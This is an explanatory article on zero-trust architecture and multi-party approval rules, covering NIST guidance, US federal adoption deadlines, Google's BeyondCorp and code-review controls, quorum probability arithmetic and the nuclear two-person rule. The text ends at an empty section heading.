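# Zero-Trust Architecture and Multi-Party Verification against Insiders and Social Engineering

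## What zero trust and multi-party verification are

Zero trust is a way of designing computer systems to check every request for access, regardless of which network it comes from or what access the system granted before. Multi-party verification requires two or more parties to approve an action that could do great harm. Organizations use both against insiders and social engineering, which ordinary network security handles badly. An insider is a person or program with legitimate access that could cause harm through malice, coercion, deception or mistake. In social engineering, an outsider deceives or pressures someone with legitimate access into doing what the outsider wants.

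Insider theft and social engineering can look identical in a server's logs. An accountant who steals from her employer logs in with her own password, on her own laptop, and sends a payment. An accountant fooled by a fake invoice does the same. In both cases the credentials are real and the software works as intended, so there is no break-in to detect.

### Why a perimeter stops neither

The older model of network security puts the defences at the edge. A firewall separates the organization's network from the internet, staff prove who they are on the way in, and machines inside the network largely accept each other's requests. The standard account of this model's weakness is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It uses the example of an airport, where passengers clear one security checkpoint and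 everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. The authors call such an area an implicit trust zone.

A network perimeter doesn't stop insiders, who are already within it, or social engineers, who can get someone within it to act for them or hand over credentials. Once an attacker has any foothold inside, the perimeter also does nothing to slow lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to the next. Rose and colleagues rank this among the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. The perimeter has also become hard to locate, because staff work from home on their own devices and much of an organization's data sits in clouds that other companies run.

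These complaints are older than the name "zero trust". The US Defense Department and its IT arm, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), published a strategy called "black core" that moved protection from the network's edge to the individual transaction. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security officers, publicized the term "de-perimeterization" for a similar shift. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, named the approach "zero trust" in 2010, though Stephen Marsh had used the phrase in a 1994 doctoral thesis about trust as something computable. Google was by then rebuilding its own internal access along these lines, under the name BeyondCorp. NIST's Special Publication 800-207 followed in August 2020 and gave governments and vendors a shared vocabulary. Zero trust, as NIST defines it, aims for accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request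 "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as it needs it.

### The seven tenets

NIST sets out seven tenets. In plain words:

1. Every data store and computing service counts as a resource to protect. An employee's own phone may count too, if it can reach company systems.
2. Location confers no trust. A request from a desk at headquarters has to meet the same requirements as one from a café, and the organization secures the traffic of both.
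3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the least privilege that will do the job. Permission to open one system does not carry over to the next.
4. The rules take circumstances into account: who is asking, from which device and program, at what hour, from where, and how far the request departs from that person's habits.
5. The organization monitors the condition of its own devices. A laptop with known security holes may get less access, or none, even though the company owns it.
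6. Identity checks come before access, and they continue during it. The system may ask a user to prove who they are again halfway through a session.
7. The organization collects as much as it can about its devices, traffic and access requests, and uses what it learns to improve the rules.

The document presents these tenets as ideals that few organizations will fully meet. The third is also looser than the definition, which specifies a decision for each request. The tenet provides for access per session, and the check on the requester may have happened only "sometime recently". A thief who takes over a session just after a valid login can therefore use it until the next recheck.

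### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee in human resources wants to read the personnel database from her company laptop. In a zero-trust design, a policy decision point decides whether to allow the request, and a policy enforcement point carries out the decision. NIST divides the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which opens or closes the connection accordingly. In the version that Rose and colleagues describe for company laptops, the enforcement point is also split into a small program (an agent) on the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database. The database communicates only with its gateway.

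The agent on the laptop intercepts her request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine runs what NIST calls a trust algorithm. It examines the request, including the operating system and application that sent it. It looks up her record and privileges, and compares the laptop's recorded state with its observed state. It applies the database's requirements, which might include a second login factor or a ban on foreign network addresses. Finally, it checks a feed of current threats.

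If the answer is yes, the policy administrator sends the agent and the gateway what they need to connect, such as a network address, a port and a session key. These instructions travel on a control plane, a channel logically separate from the one that carries the organization's ordinary data. The laptop and gateway connect only after receiving the instructions, and encrypted records then begin to flow. The connection ends when the work is finished, or earlier if the administrator cuts it off because of a time-out, a failed recheck or a security alert.

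NIST's later practice guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025), adds that resources such as the database go through their own identity and health checks when they first come online and periodically afterward. The decision point keeps re-evaluating the employee's session until it ends.

The trust algorithm determines how strict the system is. A criteria-based algorithm requires a request to meet every listed condition. A score-based one adds up weighted evidence and compares the total with a threshold, so a middling score might allow someone to read a file but not change it. Either type can evaluate each request alone ("singular"), which is fast, or also take into account the person's recent activity ("contextual"). In NIST's example, an HR employee normally opens 20 to 30 records a day. If she suddenly requests more than 100, a contextual algorithm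 can raise an alert, while a singular one may approve every request.

### What NIST built, and where the federal deadlines stand

The 2020 document is abstract on purpose. For the 2025 guide, Special Publication 1800-35, NIST's cybersecurity centre worked with 24 technology companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Cisco and Okta, to build 19 example systems from commercial products. The teams started with identity controls for on-premises resources, added cloud resources, and then moved on to designs that isolate small parts of the network. They tested the systems in scenarios such as access by employees, by a partner organization's staff and by guests without any identity, and one service calling another.

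This shows that the parts can be made to fit together, which was in doubt when vendors were all selling something called zero trust. It is much weaker evidence that the parts stop attackers. The team worked in a laboratory it had populated itself, so it already had a good idea of what was on the network. Borchert and colleagues list the lack of an adequate inventory of devices, applications and user roles among the main obstacles for real organizations. The guide also leaves out industrial control systems and Internet of Things devices.

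US federal agencies have been learning how hard it is to put real zero trust into practice. In January 2022, a White House budget office memorandum, M-22-09, gave civilian agencies until the end of fiscal year 2024 to meet specific zero-trust goals. According to MeriTalk's *How to Track Federal Progress on Zero Trust*, Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, put the 24 largest agencies "in the high 90 percent range" of expected progress but did not say exactly what the goals were. Federal News Network's *Agencies prep for next phase of ‘zero trust’ cyber upgrades* reported that the White House then asked for updated plans by 7 November 2024, with particular attention to the most valuable systems.

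Two years on, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the plans of 22 civilian agencies. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) found that as of August 2026 five had addressed the federal guidance it selected and 17 had not fully done so. GAO was auditing plans, though the headline of FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (2026) suggests a count of working systems. GAO also noted that agencies were continuing to deploy zero trust. More worryingly, FedScoop reports that three agencies had not documented their zero-trust progress on their most valuable and highest-impact systems and six had only partly done so, while the other 13 had documented it fully.

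GAO also told the departments of Agriculture, Education, Energy, and Health and Human Services to finish identifying the actors in their IT environments. A policy engine cannot make a sound decision about a user or program that has not been identified.

The Defense Department has a later deadline. It must complete 91 "target-level" activities by 30 September 2027, the date given in the Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive*. It must also complete 61 "advanced" activities by fiscal 2032, according to SC Media's *Updated Pentagon zero trust strategy release imminent*. In February 2025 the department had completed 14% of the target-level work across its 58 components, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*.

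In November 2026 DISA was still looking for a company to build a prototype identity system, which it calls "the critical first layer" of the Pentagon's zero-trust architecture, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*. A few weeks later, about ten months before the 2027 zero-trust deadline, news broke of a data breach at Cloud One, the Air Force's enterprise cloud platform. Experts took it as a sign that zero trust is a moving target, according to Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*. Zero trust remains federal policy, and the national cyber strategy of March 2026 calls for it in federal networks, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). But these figures all count plans or completed activities, not how often a malicious or deceived employee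 would get through.

### What zero trust leaves open

The employee in human resources passes every check even if she decides to sell personnel records, and so does a thief who has both her credentials and her laptop. Rose and colleagues concede this with almost the same example. Zero trust limits the damage, since her account will not open the payroll system or the engineers' servers. It also gives an attacker reason to target the particular people whose accounts open what he wants.

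Contextual algorithms close some of the gap, but they are better at catching an insider who copies many records at once than one who copies a few at a time. An employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day can copy 25 a day without departing from her pattern, and after 200 working days she has 5,000. Behavioural monitoring has even less evidence to use when a single act does the harm. A finance officer who sends one large payment to the wrong account, or an engineer who deletes the backups, may leave no unusual pattern until the damage is done.

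The 2025 guide by Borchert and colleagues describes a more ambitious system, one that also verifies whether a request "is warranted" and fits the organization's business logic. Software can confirm that a payment matches an invoice on file. But whether the invoice is genuine depends on facts outside the system, and a well-prepared fraudster will have supplied the invoice too.

All access runs through the policy engine and the policy administrator, so an employee who can edit the engine's rules can grant access that the organization never approved. NIST recommends configuring and monitoring these components properly and logging every change for audit. Logs help investigators afterwards, but they don't stop an administrator who doesn't mind being caught or has already left the country.

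### Requiring a second party

Separation of duties, a practice older than computing, guards against harmful acts that a person is permitted to perform. It divides a task so that no one person holds all the powers needed to complete it. For instance, the clerk who adds suppliers to the payment system cannot also approve payments to them. Banks use a version called maker-checker, or the four-eyes principle, in which one employee (the maker) enters a transaction and another (the checker) must confirm it before the bank carries it out.

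Multi-party authorization turns the principle into a technical rule, so the system does not act until at least one other authorized party approves. Unlike an audit, which finds the culprit after the event, it can block a theft beforehand, and it also offers some protection against honest mistakes. A bank's safe-deposit box that opens only with both the customer's key and the bank's is an earlier mechanical example, and missile crews work under a similar two-person rule. Cloud providers now sell software versions. Amazon's holds certain protected operations, such as access to an isolated backup vault, until a set number of approvers agree.

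That set number is called a quorum. Under a k-of-n rule, approval from any k of the n eligible approvers is enough, so "2 of 5" lets any two of five named people release a payment.

Quorums depend on zero trust. Requiring two approvals helps only if two different people give them, and an attacker who has taken over both accounts can satisfy the rule alone. Zero trust also depends on quorums, because changing the policy engine's rules should require a second person's approval.

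### The arithmetic of quorums

A example with assumed numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic, shows how much protection extra approvers can add. Suppose an outsider tries to deceive every eligible approver, and each one is fooled with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If the rule requires three named approvers, all three are fooled with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one attempt in a thousand.

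An attacker has more chances to succeed when there are more approvers than the rule requires. With an independent 10% chance of deceiving each approver, he fails under a 2-of-5 rule only if he deceives nobody (probability 0.9⁵ = 0.590) or exactly one person (probability 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.328). His chance of success is therefore about 8.1%, roughly eight times the 1% chance under a 2-of-2 rule, even though both rules require two approvals.

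Organizations accept the weaker rule because approvers are sometimes unavailable. If each approver is reachable 90% of the time, again independently, both members of a fixed pair are available only 81% of the time, while at least two out of five are available more than 99.9% of the time. If a rule blocks legitimate work one time in five, the organization will soon drop it or everybody will use an emergency bypass. Well-run systems do keep such a bypass, called break-glass access, but using it raises an alarm and someone reviews it afterwards. An attacker who can create or fake an emergency will try to use this bypass.

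| Rule | Outsider succeeds, approvers independent | Outsider succeeds, 5% chance of a shared deception | One approver is the attacker | Enough approvers reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 100% | 90% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 6.0% | 10% | 81% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 1% | 72.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 12.7% | 34.4% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 99.1% |

On these assumptions, 3 of 5 does better than 2 of 2 in every column, which is a decent argument for larger quorums. But five accounts now need protecting, and five people need to take the job seriously. Each person may be less careful in a group of five than in a group of two.

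Whether a requester's own approval counts towards the quorum can matter as much as the size of the quorum, as the column for a malicious approver shows. Under a two-person rule, an attacker who has to fool both approvers has a 1% chance of success, but an insider who is one of the two has to fool only his colleague, so his chance is 10%. Under a 2-of-5 rule, the insider needs approval from any one of four colleagues and succeeds about a third of the time.

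The calculation may overstate the risk of 2 of 5 because it assumes the attacker can try all five people without being stopped. If he has to approach them one at a time, and the first to become suspicious can halt the transaction, he must succeed with the first two he asks, and his chance falls back to 1%. It is therefore worth letting approvers stop an action as well as decline it.

Independence is the assumption whose failure does the most damage. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or deception defeats several safeguards at once. Three approvers may be looking at the same forged document, or at screens controlled by the same malicious software. Or the second approver may see the first one's name on the request and assume that she checked. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a deception that fools everybody, and that the approvers are otherwise independent, with a 0.001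 probability that all three are fooled. Three required approvals then fail with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051, which is roughly fifty times the figure for fully independent approvers. Adding more people of the same sort barely helps, because even ten required approvals would still fail 5% of the time.

The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of a rule's strength unless one also knows what an attacker has to compromise to obtain them, what each approver can see, and whether a single deception could reach them all. Changing what one approver looks at helps far more than adding another approver. A check is independent if the person making it uses a different source of information from the requester and is not led by the requester's answer. If a payment request arrives by email, for example, the approver might call the supplier on a number from an old contract instead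 of the number in the email. This is out-of-band verification, which means confirming a request through a separate channel that the requester did not choose or supply. Suppose one of the three approvers works this way, so that the shared deception does not reach him and the attacker has to fool him separately, again with probability 0.1. The chance that all three fail is then 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.6%, down from 5.1% with the same number of people.

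## Google: access without a trusted network, and production changes no one makes alone

Google applies zero trust to its employees' access to internal applications and requires a second person to approve many changes to the servers that hold users' data. Its engineers have published enough about both systems for readers to work out what an attacker would have to compromise at each step.

### Operation Aurora

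In mid-December 2009 Google detected intruders in its corporate systems. The company announced in *A new approach to China* (2010) that the attack came from China, and that the attackers had stolen intellectual property and targeted at least twenty other large companies. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reports that more than 30 companies were hit. The campaign became known as Operation Aurora. According to the security firm McAfee, the attackers exploited a flaw in Internet Explorer that had no published fix. They also used spear phishing (deceptive messages tailored to specific people) and then widened their access until they could freely search their victims' trade secrets.

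A perimeter does little against that kind of roaming. According to BeyondCorp's *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a website about Google's design, Aurora prompted the company to rebuild its internal access. But in *How Google adopted BeyondCorp*, Google employees Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams (2019) date the rethink to 2011 and don't mention Aurora. They cite remote work and cloud software, which were already blurring the perimeter, and the nuisance of the virtual private network (VPN) that staff needed outside the office. They add that some contractors worked in the office but needed only a few of its systems, and that people regularly brought compromised devices inside the perimeter. Aurora may well have made the project urgent, but these everyday problems were also undermining the perimeter.

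### The parts of BeyondCorp

*BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) announced that Google was removing its privileged internal network and moving its corporate applications to the public internet. This is safe only if something else replaces the protection the network provided.

Google's access system depends on an inventory of devices, because only computers and phones that Google manages may reach its corporate applications. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) reports that the inventory drew on more than 15 sources and took in about three million updates a day. Software collects some of the data, such as a laptop's operating-system version and the result of its last security scan. IT staff enter other data by hand, including the device's owner. The records are hard to merge because one source may identify a laptop by its hard drive's serial number and another by its network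 hardware, and repair staff sometimes swap parts between machines.

Each laptop also carries a certificate, a cryptographic credential that identifies the machine. The certificate alone does not grant access. A security chip can make its private key very hard to copy, and if a thief does install the certificate on a second computer, the inventory software detects the mismatch and lowers the trust level. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) considers a worse case, in which an attacker obtains the master key that Google uses to issue certificates. Forged certificates would still not work unless the attacker also corrupted the inventory, because the system distrusts any device that the inventory has not catalogued.

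Google keeps a database of users and groups, which it updates from personnel records when an employee joins, changes jobs or leaves. Employees log in through single sign-on, a central page that checks two factors and then issues a short-lived token. Google says in an infrastructure overview last updated in June 2024 that staff must now use physical security keys as the second factor instead of one-time codes. The keys respond only to the genuine site, whereas an attacker can capture a code through a fake login page and use it immediately.

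A program called the Trust Inferer assigns each device to a trust tier, and each application has a minimum tier. Google (2019) started with four tiers, from Untrusted to Highly-Privileged Access. More tiers would have allowed finer rules but would have confused everyone who had to write or follow them. A laptop that lacks a few minor security patches drops to a middle tier and loses access to some applications. One that lacks a critical patch, or whose antivirus software reports an infection, can reach only the services that repair it. A laptop reported stolen can lose access to everything.

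Employees can reach the internal web applications only through a gateway, the access proxy. The proxy consults the access control engine, which compares each request with the rules. In NIST's terms, the proxy is the policy enforcement point and the engine is the policy decision point. Some rules apply to the whole company, such as one that stops low-tier devices from submitting source code. Others apply to a single application and typically concern its users. The engine applies the first rule that matches, so the security team can put an emergency rule at the top. Cittadini and colleagues describe one such rule, added when attackers could exploit a flaw in plugins shipped with the Chrome browser. Within 30 minutes, anyone at Google with an out-of-date Chrome got a page of update instructions instead of the application.

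The previous section noted the danger of an administrator who edits the rules. At Google, one team writes the policy, another runs the inventory and a third runs the engine. An application's owners can propose changes to its own rules. Google (2019) later explained that the system can approve a change automatically if the risk is low enough, but a team that wants to open its service to riskier devices must work with security engineers. Whoever sets that risk threshold therefore has a good deal of power.

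### A request from a café

An engineer might connect her Google laptop to a café's public Wi-Fi and open the company's code-review tool. Ward and Beyer use this tool as their worked example. The example also appears in *谷歌 BeyondCorp 系列论文合集* (2019), a collection of the BeyondCorp papers that CSA大中华区, a branch of the Cloud Security Alliance, published in Chinese translation.

She connects without a VPN. The tool's public address leads to the access proxy, and her laptop presents its certificate. The certificate identifies the device but not the person, so the proxy redirects her browser to the single sign-on page. She logs in with two factors and receives a token, and the page sends her browser back to the proxy.

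The access control engine then checks that she belongs to the engineering group and has a high enough trust level. It also checks that the laptop is a managed device in good standing, with a high enough trust level of its own. The proxy forwards her request to the code-review tool if every check passes and refuses it otherwise.

At her desk in the office, the sequence is the same, except that the laptop first uses its certificate to join the local network. That network leads only to the internet and a handful of basic services, so connecting there gives her almost no extra access. An unfamiliar location can still count against her, though. Google's 2024 overview describes applications that open only to managed devices connecting "from expected networks and geographic locations".

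The engine repeats its checks on every request, which is stricter than the per-session access in NIST's tenets. Osborn and colleagues say that a change in a device's status usually reaches the gateways in under a second, but can take several minutes if the inventory has to poll a slow source. Security staff who learn that a laptop has been stolen can therefore cut off its access while the thief is using it.

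An outsider who has tricked the engineer into revealing her password still lacks her security key and a managed laptop. Malicious software on her laptop is far more dangerous, because it can send requests from the right machine while she is logged in. The Aurora attackers got in through a browser flaw. BeyondCorp might not have stopped them from taking over an employee's computer, but it would have kept them from moving freely from there to everything else on the network.

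### Moving a company onto it

Google could not switch off its old network all at once. According to Ward and Beyer, it installed a program on employees' computers that simulated the new restrictions and recorded which traffic would break them. The program identified users whose traffic was more than 99.9% compliant over 30 days. For users above 99.99%, it began blocking their remaining noncompliant traffic, and after 30 successful days of blocking, the employee's device moved to the unprivileged network. Services that could not comply received exceptions, each with a named owner and an expiry date.

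Unlike a mistake in an ordinary asset list, a typing error in the inventory by the staff who registered new laptops could lock an employee out of her work. Osborn and colleagues warn that mismatched data on a tiny fraction of devices could lock out hundreds or even thousands of people. Google also had to work out what each job required. Max Saltonstall, one of the project's managers, told eWeek (*Google Outlines Best Practices for Zero-Trust Data Access Controls*) that the company had restructured its job classifications around questions such as who needs to see source code. Tishbi and colleagues say that it took several years just to get most of the basics in place. Google has since extended the approach to its servers under the name BeyondProd, and a 2026 proposal called "Beyond Zero" would extend it to AI agents.

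### Only reviewed code gets to run

BeyondCorp controls whether an engineer can open the code-review tool, but not what code she submits through it. Code is an effective way to steal data, because a few lines added to a mail server can copy messages with less chance of detection than logging in to read them.

Google requires a second engineer to approve every such change and prevents any other code from running, according to a company document last updated in May 2024. Most of the company's source code is in one shared repository, which accepts a change only after at least one engineer other than the author has approved it. The owners of the affected system must also approve it.

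To prevent an author from getting code approved and then running a different program, Google builds programs from source code on an isolated system that the employees who use it cannot tamper with. The system also produces a signed record of the source files, the build settings and a cryptographic hash of the resulting program. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so the record links the running program to the source code that the reviewer read.

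The last step comes when someone tries to start the program. Borg, the software that distributes work across Google's servers, sends the request to a check called Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB). Under the default policy, BAB confirms that the program came from code in the official repository and that its configuration went through the same process. Borg issues the program a certificate only after it passes. Without the certificate, the program can't prove its identity to other services, so it can't get users' data from them. The check applies even to an employee whose job is to deploy that service. BAB also examines running programs at least once a day and notifies the owners of any that no longer meet the policy. Loosening the policy is a code change, so it also needs a reviewer.

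The strength of this design is the link between what the second person approved and what the machine runs. BAB can establish that an engineer approved the change, but not that she understood it or even read all of it. Reviewers also have more to read when AI writes the code.

Google also lists gaps. Its engineers often can't review every change that outside developers make to the open-source code it imports. Services without sensitive data may run under looser rules or with BAB turned off. Google also finds that human review before deployment doesn't suit some work, notably the repeated small experiments of machine-learning development. It says it uses "alternative controls" there but doesn't name them.

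### Commands, tickets and temporary access

Engineers also give commands directly to running systems, to restart a server or delete corrupted data. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book on secure and reliable systems, gives the fullest account of how the company controls these commands.

The simplest control is multi-party authorization, which requires a second engineer to approve sensitive commands. Many companies ask for approval when someone joins a group with access to production (the live systems that serve users), but the approver does not know what the new member will do with that access. An approver can judge a request for one narrow operation, such as replacing one configuration file. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend splitting powerful administrative tools into many small ones that each do a single thing.

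Business justifications give the approver some evidence. An employee who wants to look at a customer's payment details has to supply a support case number, and software checks that the case exists and belongs to that customer. Temporary access limits how long the permission lasts. An engineer might have it only for her week on call, or request it for a single task.

Zero Touch Production goes further by removing people's direct access to production. Engineers instead use tools that make predictable, controlled changes. An engineer who wants to restart a thousand servers submits the request through a tool, which can block restarting them all at once. This protects against typing errors as much as against malice, and Barrett and colleagues name fewer outages as one of Zero Touch Production's goals.

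### Three-factor authorization

Barrett and colleagues identify a common-cause failure in multi-party authorization at large companies. All the approvers use the same kind of centrally managed workstation, so an attacker who breaks into one can probably break into several. He can then make a request from one workstation and approve it from another, and the log will show two employees' names even though neither employee made or approved the request.

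Google's engineers had seen people try to solve this by giving each user two computers, one for email and browsing and a locked-down one for production. They found this expensive and hard to sustain. Users wanted the same features on both machines, and the incentive to maintain the second set of computers faded once managers stopped worrying about the problem.

Three-factor authorization uses a phone instead. When an engineer sends a risky command from her workstation, a separate service displays it on her hardened phone. The production system runs the command only after receiving a cryptographically signed message confirming that she saw and approved it on the phone. Phones are easier to lock down than workstations, and people tolerate more restrictions on them.

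In the basic form of three-factor authorization, the person who makes a request also approves it on the phone. This adds an independent device but no independent person, so it does not stop a dishonest engineer, who can approve his own command. Barrett and colleagues recommend combining it with an ordinary web-based approval by a colleague. The table covers the combinations, assuming that the colleague approves from a normal workstation and that the phones are not compromised.

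| Attacker | Colleague's approval only | Requester's phone only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dishonest engineer | Must deceive a colleague | Succeeds | Must deceive a colleague |
| Outsider controlling one workstation | Must deceive a colleague | Must deceive its user | Must deceive both |
| Outsider controlling many workstations | Succeeds | Must deceive one user | Must deceive one user |
| Dishonest engineer controlling a colleague's workstation | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
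| Two colluding engineers | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The recommended combination has a gap in the fourth row, because the engineer approves on his own phone and forges his colleague's approval on her computer. Asking her to approve on her phone too would close the gap but would interrupt her once more.

### Break-glass access and its audit

All these controls can fail and lock out the people who need to repair them, so Google keeps emergency ways to bypass them. To run an unreviewed program under BAB, a developer sets an emergency flag and writes a justification. BAB logs a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service.

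The emergency route for the zero-trust network works only from a few "panic rooms" with extra physical security. Barrett and colleagues note the irony that this fallback relies on trusting a location, which the network is designed to avoid. They advise restricting emergency access to the engineers responsible for keeping services running, monitoring every use, and testing the route regularly.

At Google, the engineer's own team usually reviews what happened afterward, for instance at a weekly meeting about the emergencies of the last on-call shift. Teammates can tell when a colleague keeps opening something he doesn't need. A central team looks for outside attackers, who might take a few odd-looking actions in each of several departments. It can also set tripwires that few employees know about.

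Broad emergency access is the hardest to audit. If an engineer opens a general command session, the log may record little more than that he opened it. Barrett and colleagues concede that a knowledgeable insider can "trivially bypass" many of the tools that record such sessions. Frequent use of emergency access is also a warning sign, because it makes each use less alarming and usually means that engineers lack a safer tool for some ordinary task.

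### A rogue engineer and a hijacked account

Suppose an engineer on a mail service that uses all the controls above wants to read his former partner's email. BeyondCorp does not stop him, because he is a real employee on a healthy laptop. But he has no standing access to mailboxes, so he must request temporary access, which requires both a support case opened by his former partner and a colleague's approval. Without the support case, the request fails before the colleague sees it.

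He could instead write code that copies the mailbox, but a reviewer would have to miss it. That could happen if the code is buried in a large, boring change. If he skips the review and builds the program himself, BAB blocks it at deployment. He could use the emergency flag to run it anyway and might read the mail before anyone reacted, but two teams would then have his name, his stated reason and a copy of his code. Google relies on this exposure to deter him, which works if he wants to keep his job.

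Suppose an outsider hijacks the same engineer's account. If he has only a phished password, the security key and the device check stop him at the login page. If he controls the engineer's laptop and the infection goes unnoticed, he gets through BeyondCorp but still needs a support case, a reviewer and an approval, just as the engineer would. He is less able than the rogue engineer to persuade a colleague. For commands that need three-factor authorization, he also needs the real engineer to approve on the phone a command that the engineer never gave. The emergency flag is a better option for him than for the engineer, because he doesn't mind if the engineer gets fired. If he uses it, only a fast response to the alarm limits what he takes.

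Two colluding engineers could do much more. One could write the code that copies the mail and the other could approve it. If either of them owns the system, BAB will accept the code as properly reviewed. They could also approve each other's commands. Google describes BAB as a defence against employees "acting alone", so collusion is outside its stated scope. Least privilege still confines the pair to the services they work on. Google also keeps the source code and a record of the approval for at least 18 months, so investigators would know whom to question.

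An engineer may not need to collude with a reviewer to get a malicious change approved. Someone who can choose among several eligible reviewers needs only the most careless one, just as an insider under a 2-of-5 rule needs only the most careless of four colleagues.

### Versions for customers

A company can make collusion among its employees harder by requiring approval from someone outside the company. Google offers its cloud customers Access Approval, which requires Google's support staff and engineers to get a customer's explicit consent before opening that customer's data. Two dishonest Google engineers would then have to deceive someone at the customer, who has little reason to do them a favour. That person may not know enough to judge whether the access is necessary, but can at least check whether anyone at the customer requested support.

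Google also added multi-party approval to Workspace, its email and office software, in April 2024. According to IT Brew's *Google wants IT pros to seek approval from other IT pros*, it covers high-impact changes by a customer's "super admins", such as turning off two-step verification for a group of users. A second super admin reviews the details in the console and approves or denies the change. If approved, it takes effect automatically. Jeroen Kemperman, who leads the account-security product, argued that an attacker would have to get past every layer of defence on two accounts and would have more chances of being caught.

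The feature was timely, because that same month a US health-sector agency had warned that callers were persuading hospital help desks to reset staff members' login factors. But the same help desk may serve both super admins, and a caller who persuades it to reset one admin's login may need little more than another phone call to get into the second account. A small organization with only one super admin can't use the feature.

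### Costs, and how good the evidence is

Barrett and colleagues admit that productivity suffers when people must wait for approval. They suggest reserving the strictest controls for the riskiest data and actions, making the approval steps easy to use, and explaining refusals. Because an explanation can also help an attacker, they would tell a stranger only "access denied" but give a trusted employee a reference code or a hint about how to proceed.

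Barrett and colleagues are more worried about approvers who don't really decide. They say that a system in which people can't say no "is of little value". An engineer may hesitate to refuse a request from a manager, or from somebody standing over her desk. She may lack the context to judge it, or have approved so many harmless requests that she no longer reads them. Besides making requests narrower, they propose letting her refer an approval to a security team afterwards, and having independent auditors check all approvals of a certain type, or a sample.

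These replies are sensible, but most of them take effect after the approval. If an engineer gives in to her manager at noon and reports it at one, her report helps the investigators, but the data may already be gone. Barrett and colleagues also don't say how often Google's approvers refuse a request or catch a planted bad one. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether the second engineer is closer to the careful approver in the previous section's arithmetic or to one who approves everything.

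Nearly all the evidence comes from Google employees describing their own work. Osborn and colleagues "believe" that BeyondCorp has substantially improved the company's security, and they report that a larger share of its devices now has the latest patches, without saying how much larger. The published accounts explain the mechanisms in detail, and they make sense, but the accounts don't include a count of thefts stopped or an outside team's attempt to defeat the controls. Google runs its own mock attacks, but its overview doesn't give the results.

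Other companies would also have a harder time adopting the design. Google says BAB was easier to adopt because most of its teams already shared one code repository, review process, build system and deployment system. A firm with a dozen build systems would have to merge them first or write the deployment check separately for each one.

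## The two-person rule: missile crews and the NSA after Snowden

The US Air Force requires two officers to act together before a crew can launch a nuclear missile. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, announced a two-person rule in 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden copied a huge number of its secret files. The Air Force could build much of its rule into locks and switches, but the NSA had to apply its rule to ordinary computer maintenance. Three years later, auditors found that the NSA had only partly put the rule in place.

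### How a Minuteman crew launches a missile

The Minuteman III, the United States' land-based intercontinental missile, sits in an underground silo. Two officers in a separate launch control centre monitor it and can send it commands.

When a launch order arrives, the officers compare a code in the order with a code in a sealed authenticator, which they keep in a safe. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires both officers to authenticate the order before they send an enable or launch command. An outsider who transmits a convincing fake order still lacks the code, which is sealed in the safe. An officer who wants to pass off a fake order as genuine has to do so in front of a colleague who can read both codes.

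The safe has two locks, and each officer can open only one, so neither can take out the authenticator alone to copy or swap it.

To launch, the two officers each turn a key at the same time. One officer might steal the other's key or take it by force, so the designers put the key switches too far apart for one person to reach both. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, an entry on a nuclear reference site, explains that the crew must turn both keys within a short interval, so one person can't turn the first and then run to the second. An accomplice could turn the second key, but the Air Force partly guards against this by requiring both officers to stay awake whenever a visitor other than certain senior commanders is in the centre.

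The two officers might also turn rogue together. Air Force rules normally require at least two centres in a squadron to be able to monitor each missile and block its launch. If only one centre can do so, its crew must switch to special procedures or have the missile made safe. A launch command from a single centre counts as one vote and starts a timer of at least 30 minutes, which gives the other crews time to notice and inhibit it. This is a time lock, a forced delay between approval and execution during which someone can cancel the action. Popular accounts say that a second centre's crew must also turn its keys, making four keys in all, but under the rules a single centre's command can take effect if no other crew inhibits it in time. The rules presumably allow this so that one surviving centre could still launch after an attack had destroyed the others.

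The same rules cover people who never sit at the console. No individual or code courier team may hold all the codes needed to enable or launch a weapon. Two people together must put tamper-evident seals on the launch panels, and two must inspect the seals at every change of crew. On missile submarines, some of the keys are in safes that even the whole crew acting together can't open, because the combination comes only with the launch order.

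These checks establish that an order is authentic, but not whether anyone should obey it. Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him. No second person has to approve the president's decision to launch, and every officer works from the same order, so requiring more keys in the silo would not add a check on that decision.

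### What the second person must be able to see

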